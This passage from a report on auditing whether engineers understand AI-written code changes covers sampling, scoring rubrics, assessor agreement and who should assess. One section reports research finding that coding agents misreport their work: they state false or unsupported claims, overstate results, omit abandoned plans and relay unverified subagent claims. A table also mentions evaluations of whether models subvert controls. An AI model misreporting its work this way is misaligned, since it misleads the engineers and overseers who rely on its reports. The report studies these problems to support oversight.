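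The same formula shows how much a comparison with human-written code can reveal. Suppose an audit draws 200 AI-made changes and 50 human-written ones, and 120 (60%) of the AI-made changes and 38 (76%) of the human-written ones pass. The gap is 16 percentage points, with an interval of about 2 to 30. This suggests that AI has something to do with the shortfall, but the interval is too wide to tell how much.

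### Comparing teams

Managers will want to know which teams understand their changes least, but an audit of ordinary size is too small to show this. If ten teams share 200 interviews, each gets 20. A team with 15 passes has an interval of 53 to 89 per cent. Even if all ten teams had a true pass rate of 75 per cent, the best result would typically be about 30 points above the worst by chance alone, so a ranking of the teams would mean almost nothing.

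Telling a team at 75 per cent from one at 65 per cent takes 329 interviews in each, so ten teams need 3,290. That still isn't enough to rank all ten. Ten teams make 45 pairs, and with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm for each pair, the developer should expect to find about two differences that aren't real if all the teams are equal. Dividing an overall risk of 5 per cent among the pairs raises the requirement to about 706 interviews per team, or more than 7,000 in total.

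The finite-population adjustment reduces the number of interviews needed. If each team made 1,200 changes and the developer only wants to compare how well the teams understood that quarter's changes, the sample per team falls from 329 to about 260. Ten teams would still need about 2,600 interviews, which makes it hard to follow the advice of Tavantzis and colleagues to measure teams instead of individuals. A developer can follow the spirit of that advice by reading the assessors' notes on each team's failures and looking for a common cause, such as missing design records, without publishing a rate for each team.

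### Several changes from the same engineer

Questioning 50 engineers about four changes each may be convenient, but it gives a less precise result than questioning 200 engineers about one change each. An engineer who understands one change well is more likely to understand the next, so a second interview with the same engineer adds less information than an interview with someone else. The intraclass correlation measures how similar each engineer's results are across changes. It is 0 if an engineer's result on one change gives no indication of the result on another, and 1 if each engineer either passes on every change or fails on every change.

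With m changes from each engineer, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1) × the correlation. For four changes per engineer and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. The 200 interviews give an estimate about as precise as 200 ÷ 1.9, or about 105, independent ones would, and the interval around 75 per cent widens to about 66 to 82.

| Engineers chosen | Changes from each | Design effect | Equivalent independent interviews |
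|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.3 | 154 |
| 50 | 4 | 1.9 | 105 |
| 20 | 10 | 3.7 | 54 |

The 0.3 is an assumption, since nobody has published an audit from which to estimate it. It is unlikely to be near zero, because the experiments found large differences between people with different background knowledge and ways of using AI. The first round of an audit could measure it. Until then, testing one change per engineer is the safest design if there are enough engineers. Assuming each change takes 3.75 hours of staff time, testing a second change from the same engineer is worthwhile only if recruiting another engineer would take more than about 3.2 extra hours.

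The penalty for clustering depends on how the assessors choose the engineers. If they draw changes at random from the whole frame, some engineers will come up several times, but the ordinary interval still applies to the pass rate of that frame, as long as one interview doesn't affect another. If the company has only 50 responsible engineers and the assessors question all of them, each engineer is a stratum, because chance plays no part in which engineers are chosen. If the engineers are responsible for similar numbers of changes, the same 200 interviews give about as much precision as 286 interviews about changes drawn at random from the whole frame (200 ÷ 0.7). But the penalty applies again if the company wants to draw conclusions about future staff.

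Statistical software can correct an interval for clustering by adding a term for every pair of results from the same cluster. Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction gave unreliable intervals with small samples, and they prefer a Bayesian model that estimates how much clusters differ.

### Stopping early

Sequential sampling means checking the results as they come in and stopping when they are clear enough. It can save a lot of work, but it needs a stopping rule designed for repeated checks. *Sequential Certification of Partially Identified Product Targets* (2026) points out that an ordinary confidence interval may lose its stated coverage if someone checks it repeatedly to decide when to stop. With five evenly spaced checks, a 95 per cent interval misses the true rate at least once about 14 per cent of the time.

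GAO warns auditors against a common version of this mistake, which is to reuse its tables to extend a sample. An auditor who finds one deviation in 45 items might test another 33 because the table allows one deviation in 78. If the true deviation rate is 5 per cent, this raises the chance of accepting the control from 10 to 14 per cent. If the auditor is also willing to continue to 105 items and accept two deviations, the chance rises to 17 per cent.

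The simplest safe rule is to stop once the remaining interviews can't change the decision. If the standard allows four failures in 158 interviews, the audit can stop at the fifth failure. With a true failure rate of 25 per cent, this takes 20 interviews on average, which saves 138. However, the assessors must prepare their questions as they go, because preparing them all in advance would use up much of the time saved.

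Financial auditors also use plans with several stages. In one four-stage plan, for a tolerable rate of 5 per cent and a 10 per cent risk of wrongly accepting the control, the auditor first tests 50 items. The auditor accepts the control if there are no deviations and rejects it if there are four or more. If there are one to three, the auditor tests up to three more groups of 51, and accepts the control if the running total is no more than one after 101 items, two after 152 or three after 203. If the true deviation rate is 0.5 per cent, the auditor tests about 65 items on average, compared with 77 for a fixed sample. If the result is close, the auditor may have to test all 203.

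More flexible methods use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remains valid however often someone looks at it. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, developed one for experts who check species labels in wildlife records. Before each check, their method uses earlier results to predict which groups of records are the most uncertain, and is more likely to select from large, uncertain groups. It then weights the result to correct for this, so poor predictions make the audit slower but don't bias it. For each possible error rate, the method keeps a running score of the evidence against that rate and rejects the rate when the score gets high enough. The remaining rates form the interval.

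They tested the method on 33,403 labels from Kenya, aiming for a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95.5 per cent confidence. It needed a median of 603 checks, compared with 4,021 for an older confidence sequence and 1,481 for a fixed sample using the textbook interval. Most of the saving over the fixed sample probably came from choosing informative records, since the older confidence sequence needed more checks than the fixed sample. On two other datasets, the textbook interval reached the target with fewer checks than the new method, although it is only an approximation and the comparison gave it the true variance.

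An AI developer would have little basis for such predictions in its first audit, but later audits could use the results of earlier rounds. Waiting for each result before scheduling the next interview would also be impractical, so dividing the interviews into two to four groups is more realistic. Early stopping suits a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a stratum meets its standard. If the main purpose is to publish a pass rate, the assessors should finish the planned sample, because a sample that ends at the fifth failure tends to overstate the failure rate.

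### What the interviews cost

Suppose testing each change takes 45 minutes of the engineer's time and 90 minutes from each of two assessors, including preparation and scoring. That is 3.75 hours per change, so testing 200 changes takes 750 hours, 600 of them from the assessors. Testing all 12,000 changes in the quarter would take 45,000 hours.

| Purpose | Interviews | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
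| Show that fewer than 5% would fail | 60 | 225 |
| Estimate the pass rate to within 6 points | 200 | 750 |
| Show that fewer than 1% would fail, in a stratum of 600 | 235 | 881 |
| Show that fewer than 1% would fail, in a large stratum | 299 | 1,121 |
| Detect a fall from 75% to 65% | 329 per round | 1,234 per round |
| Tell any two of ten teams apart at 75% and 65% | 3,290 | 12,338 |

At an assumed $200 an hour, an audit of 200 changes would cost $150,000, or $750 per change. A company that trains frontier models will probably find the money more easily than the 600 hours of work needed from people who know the systems well enough to write an answer key and had no part in the changes.

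The 90-minute figure may well be too optimistic, because the assessors have to understand code that perhaps nobody has studied before. If each assessor needed four hours per change, the total for 200 changes would rise to 1,750 hours. A small pilot would show which figure is closer.

The most obvious way to save time is to have the second assessor work on only a random quarter of the changes. An audit of 200 changes would then take 525 hours instead of 750. Or the developer could keep the 750 hours and interview engineers about 285 changes, which would reduce the margin of error from 6 points to 5. Whether it is wise to use the second assessor less depends on how often two assessors disagree.

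## How should the answers be scored?

Two assessors are more likely to disagree if each decides during the interview what counts as a good answer. They should settle that beforehand with a rubric, which describes what earns each mark, and an answer key, which records the correct answers for the change being discussed. Assessors will still make some mistakes, and the audit needs to measure these because they can affect the pass rate more than the random selection of changes does.

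### A rubric for one change

The rubric below covers the data loader's retry rule, which retries a failed read after one, two and four seconds, then logs the shard's name and moves on. The answer to each of its four questions earns 0, 1 or 2 points. The example answers are invented.

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism.** If a read fails halfway and the retry succeeds, why doesn't the model train on the first half twice? | "The retry logic takes care of duplicates." | "The loader reads the shard again from the start." | "It passes nothing on until it has the whole shard, so it throws the half-read copy away." |
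| **Rationale.** Why skip the shard instead of stopping the run? | "It's best practice." | "So that the run keeps going." | "Stopping leaves the chips idle, and we could afford to lose a few shards. If storage failed every hour, I'd rather stop." |
| **Limits.** What kind of storage problem does the rule handle badly? | "None, that's what it's for." | "Long outages. It gives up after seven seconds." | "Long outages. It loses a shard every seven seconds, so ten minutes would cost us about 85 in a row, and nothing would stop the run." |
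| **Prediction.** Storage fails just before the loader opens shard 40 and recovers 20 seconds later. Which shards does it skip? | "None. It waits for storage to come back." | "Three. Each one takes seven seconds." | "40 and 41. It gets 42 on the last try, after 21 seconds." |

The answers in the middle column are partly right. For instance, the loader does start the shard again, but that doesn't explain why the first half hadn't already reached the model.

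A reasonable pass rule is to require a 2 for mechanism and prediction and at least a 1 for rationale and limits. For high-stakes changes, the developer could require a 2 for limits as well. If the rule were instead a total of six out of eight, an engineer could pass with a 0 on prediction and no idea what the rule would do in an outage. But with separate requirements, a single mistake can fail an engineer. If an engineer who understands the change has a 95 per cent chance of getting the required mark on each question, and the chances are independent, only 81 per cent of such engineers will pass. The assessor should therefore ask a follow-up question before giving any mark that would fail someone.

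Teachers of programming have studied this kind of scoring more than anyone else. They use "explain in plain English" questions, in which students read a short piece of code and describe what it does. Chen, Azad and colleagues (2020), in *A Validated Scoring Rubric for Explain-in-Plain-English Questions*, started with four levels and found the scores too unreliable, because answers varied in correctness, ambiguity and level of detail all at once. They moved to seven levels, with an example for each, and chose the lowest level when an answer might fit several.

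One of their middle levels is for answers too vague to call right or wrong, such as a student's statement that a function "decreases scale of vector x by y", which could mean subtraction or division. In an interview, an assessor can ask the engineer which they mean, so three levels may be enough for an audit, although nobody has tested this. A student who describes the code line by line gets at most 1 on their scale of 0 to 6, and an engineer who reads the code aloud shouldn't get much credit either.

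### Making the answer key

One assessor reads the change, its tests and the surrounding code, and drafts an answer to every question. The other assessor answers the same questions without seeing the draft. If their answers differ, either the question is ambiguous or somebody has misread the code, and running the code will often show which. The finished answer key lists the facts an answer needs for each mark, other answers that deserve the same mark, and the evidence for each fact. The assessors then deposit the key's hash, as they did with their secret number for the draw, so that nobody can adjust the key after hearing the engineer.

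Small, separate facts are easier to mark than general impressions. Balepur and colleagues turned the requirements for their students' websites into 15 yes-or-no rules, such as whether the page is centred. When two of the researchers scored 20 students' code, they agreed on 98 per cent of the rules. Explanations won't divide into rules as neatly, but "says that the loader holds back partial reads" is still easier to check than "explains the mechanism well".

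Assessors who plant a fault know the answer, but they should still run the altered version to confirm that it misbehaves. They should also give credit to an engineer who finds a real bug that nobody planted.

*Uncovering Code Insights* (Nevo, Raz and Yorav, 2025) describes a tool that gathers the evidence for a rationale, which is scattered across old discussions. Given a few lines of code, the tool lists the commits that touched them, drops trivial ones such as renamed variables, and follows the rest to their pull requests and the issues that prompted them. A language model then explains why the code exists, and another model checks the explanation. The checking model gave inconsistent results when asked for an overall score. It did better when it first listed the explanation's factual claims and then compared each one with the evidence. Assessors can mark an interview transcript in the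 same way.

### When the AI made the choice

Sometimes the AI's own description is the only record of why a change was made in a particular way, and that description may be wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents with logs of the agents' actions. In 37 per cent of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the logs supported.

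They also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Most (69 per cent) overstated what the work had achieved. Another 12 per cent were faulty technical explanations, which are the bigger danger for an answer key. In one case, an agent was investigating a silent audio player, and a delegated assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving any sound. The agent reported this as the established cause, although the logs contained no evidence that isolated that component. The 12 per cent is a share of the claims that users caught, and users probably notice a missing feature more readily than a false reason, so it doesn't measure how often agents' explanations are wrong.

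The figure for pull requests is much lower. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found a serious mismatch between description and code in 1.7 per cent of 23,247 agent pull requests, ranging from 0.4 per cent for Devin to 8.7 per cent for GitHub Copilot. Of the mismatches they classified by hand, 45 per cent described changes that weren't in the code, which was the most common type. But their automatic measure is crude, because it checks whether the description is about as long as the change warrants, mentions the right types of file and suits the type of task. It caught only 55 per cent of the mismatches that people had identified in a test set, and it couldn't detect a false reason for a real change.

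Agents also leave a lot out of their reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that, across 5,115 coding sessions, an agent's final report referred to about one in eleven of its actions. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. An answer key based on the report could therefore describe an approach the agent abandoned. Errors can also pass between agents that share the work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

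None of this research tested whether an agent's stated reason for a design choice actually led to the choice, and there may be no way to find out. The key should therefore credit good reasons to accept the change, which the assessors can check.

Suppose the AI wrote in its pull request that three retries were enough because most storage outages last less than five seconds, but the session log shows that it never checked any outage records. The assessors mark the claim as unsupported. An engineer who repeats it as a fact gets a 1 for rationale. One who says, "The agent claimed that, so I checked last month's outages, and it was about right", gets a 2 if the records support this. So does one who says, "I don't know why it chose three, but I kept it because a longer wait would have delayed the whole run", if that is true.

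AI can help the assessors check the AI's account. Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim in a report with the logs, guided by their list of common errors. It found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 60 per cent when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector still missed about one in eight, so the assessors should check by hand any claim that an answer's mark depends on.

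### Predictions and confidence

Predictions take the least judgement to score, because the assessors can run the code. For the question about shard 40, they would connect the loader to simulated storage that fails for 20 seconds, then save the list of skipped shards. They should use the version the engineer accepted, since later changes may behave differently. If the result differs from the answer they expected, they correct the key. When results vary from run to run, as training results often do, the assessors need to run the code several times and accept a range of answers.

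The assessors can also ask the engineer how likely the prediction is to be right. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures how good such probabilities are. To calculate it, the assessors square the difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the prediction was right, 0 if it was wrong), then average the squares. A lower score is better.

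| Stated confidence | Was the prediction right? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| 60% | Yes | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| 95% | No | (0.95 − 0)² = 0.90 |

The penalties add up to 1.20, for a Brier score of 0.24. Someone who said 50 per cent every time would score 0.25, so four correct predictions out of five barely made up for one confident mistake. If the engineer had been only 60 per cent sure of the wrong prediction, the score would have been 0.13.

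Squaring the difference gives engineers a reason to state their confidence honestly. If an engineer has a probability q of being right and states a probability p, the average penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the penalty is lowest when p equals q. Without the square, an engineer with a 70 per cent chance of being right would do best to claim certainty.

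An interview about a single change may include only one or two predictions, and even five are too few to judge whether one engineer's confidence is justified. The assessors should pool the predictions from all the interviews and report, for example, what share of those made with at least 90 per cent confidence were right. If only two thirds were, engineers are approving changes with far too much confidence. An engineer's stated confidence shouldn't affect whether they pass, because a cautious engineer who predicts correctly understands the change as well as a confident one who does.

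### Do assessors agree?

To find out how much the marks depend on the assessor, two people have to score the same interview separately. The second assessor should work from a transcript that omits the engineer's name and the first assessor's marks. Chen and colleagues kept a score if both scorers gave it. Otherwise, a third person scored the answer independently, then either decided the score or discussed it with the other two until they agreed.

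Suppose the assessors double-score a random quarter of 200 interviews:

| | Second assessor passes | Second assessor fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor passes | 33 | 4 | 37 |
| First assessor fails | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 50 |

They agree on 43 of 50, or 86 per cent. Some of that agreement is luck. The first assessor passes 74 per cent of the engineers and the second passes 72 per cent, so if they scored at random at those rates, they would agree 0.74 × 0.72 + 0.26 × 0.28 = 61 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieve:

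(0.86 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61) = 0.65 (before rounding, the chance agreement is 0.606)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, rates 0.40 to 0.75 as fair to good, but warns that such scales are controversial because nobody can prove them. With only 50 interviews, the 95 per cent interval for this kappa is roughly 0.40 to 0.89, so the developer can't tell whether the assessors' agreement is mediocre or excellent. Kappa also falls when nearly everyone passes. If both assessors passed 43 engineers and disagreed about the other seven as before, they would still agree 86 per cent of the time, but kappa would be slightly below zero. The developer should publish the table as well as the kappa.

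A rubric doesn't guarantee that scorers will agree. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper that tested AI models on security questions, two of the researchers scored the models' answers against written rubrics, with kappas of only 0.41 and 0.42. Chen and colleagues got better agreement on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which also accounts for how far apart two scores are. Their median alpha across 52 questions was 0.775, just below the usual cut-off of 0.8. They had trained new scorers by explaining examples of each level, then having them score about a dozen answers with feedback, and then another set.

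One of their questions had an alpha below zero, meaning the two scorers agreed less than they would have by chance. The code in that question printed each number in a list on its own line. One scorer consistently gave 3 to answers that left out "on its own line", and the other gave 6. They hadn't discussed the question beforehand. An audit has this problem with every change, because each one needs a new key. Both assessors should therefore agree on what the key requires before the first interview.

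Radiologists have compared blind scoring with ordinary peer review. In RADPEER, an American College of Radiology programme, radiologists rate colleagues' earlier readings of scans. According to *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, critics say that RADPEER and similar programmes find suspiciously few serious disagreements, while blinded studies report disagreement rates of up to 30 per cent or more. Some attribute the difference to a reluctance to criticise colleagues. The blinded studies may also include more abnormal scans, which leave more to disagree about.

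That second explanation fits less well with *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans* (2015), in which eight neuroradiologists gave each of 119 randomly selected scans two blind readings. The readings contradicted each other in 15.1 per cent of cases and differed on the location or severity of a finding in 9.2 per cent. Disagreement was still more common than peer-review programmes report. An assessor who can see that a colleague has already passed an engineer may likewise hesitate to disagree, which would make the kappa too high.

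### Rebuilding the code from the explanation

Another method avoids human judgement by having a language model write code from the explanation. The explanation counts as good enough if the new code passes the same tests as the original. In *Code Generation Based Grading*, Smith and Zilles (2023) tried this with GPT-4 on 6,380 student answers to 42 "explain in plain English" questions. The method's verdicts agreed with the human graders' with a kappa of 0.58. Taking a majority vote over five GPT-4 versions of the code made no difference.

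Most disagreements were over answers that GPT-4's code passed and human graders failed. The graders wanted students to recognise that a function computes an average, but "the sum of the elements divided by the length of the list" was enough for GPT-4 to write correct code. The method was also too strict on some questions about text handling, where it failed good answers that referred to variables from the original code, which GPT-4 couldn't see.

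An engineer with the code open could pass this test by describing the retry rule line by line. A vague answer might pass too. Delays of one, two and four seconds are common, so a capable model told to "retry a few times with increasing delays, then skip" may well write the same rule. The tests also don't show whether the engineer knows why skipping is acceptable. The method works best as a low-effort extra check on small, self-contained functions, where the assessors can write tests for the unusual cases they expect a good explanation to mention.

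### Can AI score the answers?

The best AI graders now match or beat human graders on some exams. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had AI models grade a programming exam taken by 570 students. Two people had already graded each student's exam. The best model, a version of Google's Gemini, differed from the average of the two human grades by an average of 1.64 points out of 35, while the two humans differed from each other by an average of 2.61. That comparison favors the model because averaging two grades removes some of the human error, but the model was still more accurate than one human grader in a fairer test.

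A model's grading accuracy depends heavily on its instructions. When Habibullah and colleagues told the models to be harsh and to "never give partial credit" for code that didn't run correctly, 14 of the 17 models with downloadable weights became badly inaccurate, and three of them gave almost every student zero. The leading closed models were much less affected. On a second exam, the same instructions made seven of the 17 more accurate, because they had been too generous before. The answer key also affected the scores. One of the cheaper Gemini models marked 1.8 points too low on average with a reference solution and 3.3 points too high without one.

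Other research supports using a detailed rubric but suggests that AI graders do better on easy questions. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of up to 0.886 between AI and human grades for 1,200 answers. A structured rubric improved every model's agreement with people, and agreement was highest on the least demanding questions. *Autograding "Explain in Plain English" questions using NLP* (Fowler, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that automated graders were 87 to 89 per cent accurate on such questions, about as good as trained teaching assistants.

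In an audit, the AI grader would have to mark answers to new questions about unfamiliar code, and there would be at most a few answers per question to check its marking against. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested a Claude model on a task closer to this, asking it whether a session's log supported the agent's claims. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human coder judged unsupported. Its agreement with the coder was low (kappa 0.185), so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. It was a small 2025 model, and the success of Yang and colleagues' detector suggests that a stronger model with better instructions would do much better.

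Accepting a score because two AI graders agree on it would be a weak safeguard. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) found that models agreed closely with one another but much less with teachers. For now, an AI grader is best used to score every transcript after the human assessor has done so. If the two scores disagree, another person should review the interview. Assessors should also reread some interviews where the two scores agree, because the AI grader and the assessor may make the same mistake.

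### Correcting the pass rate for scoring errors

Suppose the assessors correctly pass 90 per cent of the engineers who understand their changes, but correctly fail only 60 per cent of those who don't. The other 40 per cent talk their way through. If the true pass rate is t, the observed rate is:

0.9 × t + 0.4 × (1 − t) = 0.4 + 0.5t

An observed rate of 75 per cent therefore means a true rate of (0.75 − 0.4) ÷ 0.5, or 70 per cent. The true rate is the observed rate minus the pass rate among engineers who don't understand the change, all divided by how much higher the pass rate is among those who do. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

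| True pass rate | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 60% |
| 70% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 87.5% |

The errors make a bad company look better than it is and a very good one look worse. Correcting for them involves dividing by 0.5, which doubles the width of the confidence interval. For 150 passes in 200 interviews, the interval of 68.6 to 80.5 per cent becomes 57 to 81 per cent. The high-stakes stratum, where 36 of 60 passed, has a corrected rate of 40 per cent, with an interval of 15 to 63 per cent.

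Scoring errors also make trends harder to detect, because a ten-point fall in understanding lowers the observed pass rate by only five points. To detect a fall in understanding from 75 to 65 per cent, the assessors would need nearly 1,200 interviews per round instead of 329. The errors would also make it almost impossible to show that failures are rare. Even if every engineer understood their change, each would have only a 90 per cent chance of passing, so the chance of 60 passes in a row would be about 1 in 550.

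A low kappa is an early warning of errors this large. If two such assessors made their mistakes independently and the true pass rate was 70 per cent, they would agree on 73 per cent of interviews, with a kappa of only 0.28. But a high kappa doesn't prove that the scores are accurate, since the same fluent answers may fool both assessors.

To estimate the error rates, the developer can add interviews with people whose understanding it already knows. Engineers who recently designed and repaired a change by hand should pass, while colleagues who have had ten minutes with the AI's summary and been told to bluff should fail. The assessors shouldn't know which interviews these are, and the results shouldn't count towards the pass rate. If 36 of 40 people in the first group pass and 24 of 40 in the second fail, the estimates are the 90 and 60 per cent used above. Using such small groups adds uncertainty,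 and the margin of error on the corrected pass rate grows from 12 points to about 20. With 150 people in each group, it would be about 15.

These test cases are also easier to tell apart than most real ones. Many engineers will half understand a change, and the assessors will make more mistakes about them than about an expert or a bluffer. A better but slower check is to give a much longer test to the engineers from some randomly chosen real interviews, perhaps two hours with a working modification to make, and treat its result as the correct one.

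Reducing the assessors' errors usually takes less work than compensating for them with more interviews. Offsetting the doubled interval would take 800 interviews instead of 200, even if the developer knew the error rates exactly. If better questions, keys and training enabled the assessors to pass 95 per cent of those who understand and fail 90 per cent of those who don't, the margin with 200 interviews would be about 7 points, compared with 6 with perfect scoring. The developer should publish both the observed and corrected rates, with the results of the test cases, so that readers can redo the correction if they think the assessors were more easily fooled than the test cases suggest.

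## Who should do the assessing?

An assessor may pass an engineer who doesn't understand a change because the assessor doesn't know the code well enough to recognize a fluent but poor answer. The assessor may also recognize the poor answer and pass the engineer anyway. Training and a good answer key help with the first problem. The second depends on who chooses and pays the assessor, and on what consequences the assessor would face for repeatedly failing engineers. Unfortunately, the people under the least pressure to be lenient are usually also the least familiar with the code.

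### Four kinds of assessor

A developer could use colleagues from another team, an internal audit group that reports to the board instead of the head of research, an outside evaluator who works inside the company, or a government inspector. Typically, they would compare like this:

| Assessor | Knowledge of the codebase | Access | Pay | Power to publish | Reasons to be lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
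| Colleagues | High | They have most of it already | Salary from the research budget | None | The engineer may assess their work next quarter |
| Internal audit group | Moderate, if it can recruit engineers | Wide, if the board insists | Salary set outside research | Usually none beyond the board | A bad result embarrasses their employer |
| Embedded outside evaluator | Low at first | Whatever the agreement allows | The developer, a donor or a shared fund | Its own report, often with redactions | It wants to be invited back |
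| Government inspector | Low, unless hired from the industry | Set by law | Taxes or a levy | Set by law | Hopes of a job in the industry |

Colleagues are the obvious assessors for a pilot, because they can write an answer key in an afternoon, while an outsider might need days. But they have to keep working with the people they fail, and may be as reluctant to criticise colleagues as radiologists seem to be in peer review.

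An internal audit group can more easily be strict, since the head of research can't cut its budget. But the public sees only what the company decides to release. The company could publish good quarterly pass rates and withhold bad ones as confidential.

### An experiment with environmental auditors

There is good evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution for the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different system. About half of the 473 plants kept the old arrangement. The others were assigned auditors at random, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent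 engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates in the air, when the true figure was 59 per cent. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. More honest auditing also led the plants to cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

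The experiment changed assignment, payment and re-checks together, so it can't establish how much each contributed. An AI developer could copy some of them more easily than others:

- **Re-checks** need no one's cooperation except the second body's. The developer can record the interviews and have outsiders score a random sample again.
- **Random assignment** is easy among colleagues, as long as nobody assesses their own team. Among outside bodies, it needs several that are qualified.
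- **Central payment** is beyond any one company, because a pool that it fills and controls is just its own money.
- **Pay for accuracy** is possible once there are re-checks, but it would reward assessors for guessing what the second body will decide.

A shared pool would be practical if several developers paid into it. The same evaluator can already work for competitors. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though the company considers pooled or government funding better.

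The comparison with Gujarat is limited because re-scoring an interview only gives a second opinion, while repeating a pollution measurement can show what is coming out of the chimney. Re-checks should therefore work best for prediction questions, where answers can be checked against the code, and less well for questions about the rationale. The bunching of readings still suggests a simple test for any audit. If far more engineers barely pass than narrowly fail, the assessors may be rounding scores up.

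### How the US inspects accounting firms

The PCAOB's inspections of accounting firms are probably the closest thing to an explanation audit by a public inspector. Every year, the PCAOB must inspect each firm that audits more than 100 listed companies, and it must inspect smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors choose which of the firm's audits to examine, partly by risk and partly at random, and the firm has no say in the choice. They read selected parts of the working papers and question the people who did the work. A levy on listed companies and brokers pays for the inspections, so the accounting firm isn't the inspectors' client.

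The inspectors are mostly experienced auditors. In 2024, they found that the firm hadn't gathered adequate evidence for its opinion in 39 per cent of the audits they reviewed, compared with 46 per cent in 2023. As with the Joint Commission's tracers, these figures aren't estimates for all audits, because inspectors favour risky ones. Inspectors also judge the work rather than the people, so a team that explained a bad audit well could still get a deficiency.

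The PCAOB publishes the deficiencies it finds in individual audits, but it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. Explanation audits could follow a similar rule. The company would publish its pass rate immediately and have a year to address the causes of failures before the assessors described them publicly.

Public inspectors have their own conflicts of interest. In 2019, the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined the accounting firm KPMG $50 million, partly because senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of the information came from former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired. KPMG then reviewed and revised its working papers for those audits. The same temptation arises when a developer hires people who have assessed it, and it would like to hire the best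 assessors.

### Outsiders at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its own risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto them. Anthropic also says there that evaluators need expertise and shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

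OpenAI followed in November with pilots involving four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conversations with staff, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The four organisations have much narrower remits than METR has at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its own assessments, with narrow redactions |
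| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of AI agents | Its own findings, with possible redactions and delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would detect it | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception | Results for released models only |
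| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

None of these remits covers whether staff understand the work that AI does for them, and neither do the commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made to the White House in December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. An independent board committee should aim to meet by that January date to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

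METR's role at Anthropic would be the easiest to extend to these audits. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as people who can speak directly to employees, assess how a company operates and identify its blind spots. Changes that nobody understands are one such blind spot. The October announcement adds that Anthropic wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. An explanation audit would measure the company's own understanding.

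METR also has experience interviewing staff. It used interviews with key employees as evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, and held about fifteen more for its first report from inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Those interviews gathered information about the company, whereas an explanation audit would test the person answering. That would be a less friendly conversation and would need a separate agreement with staff.

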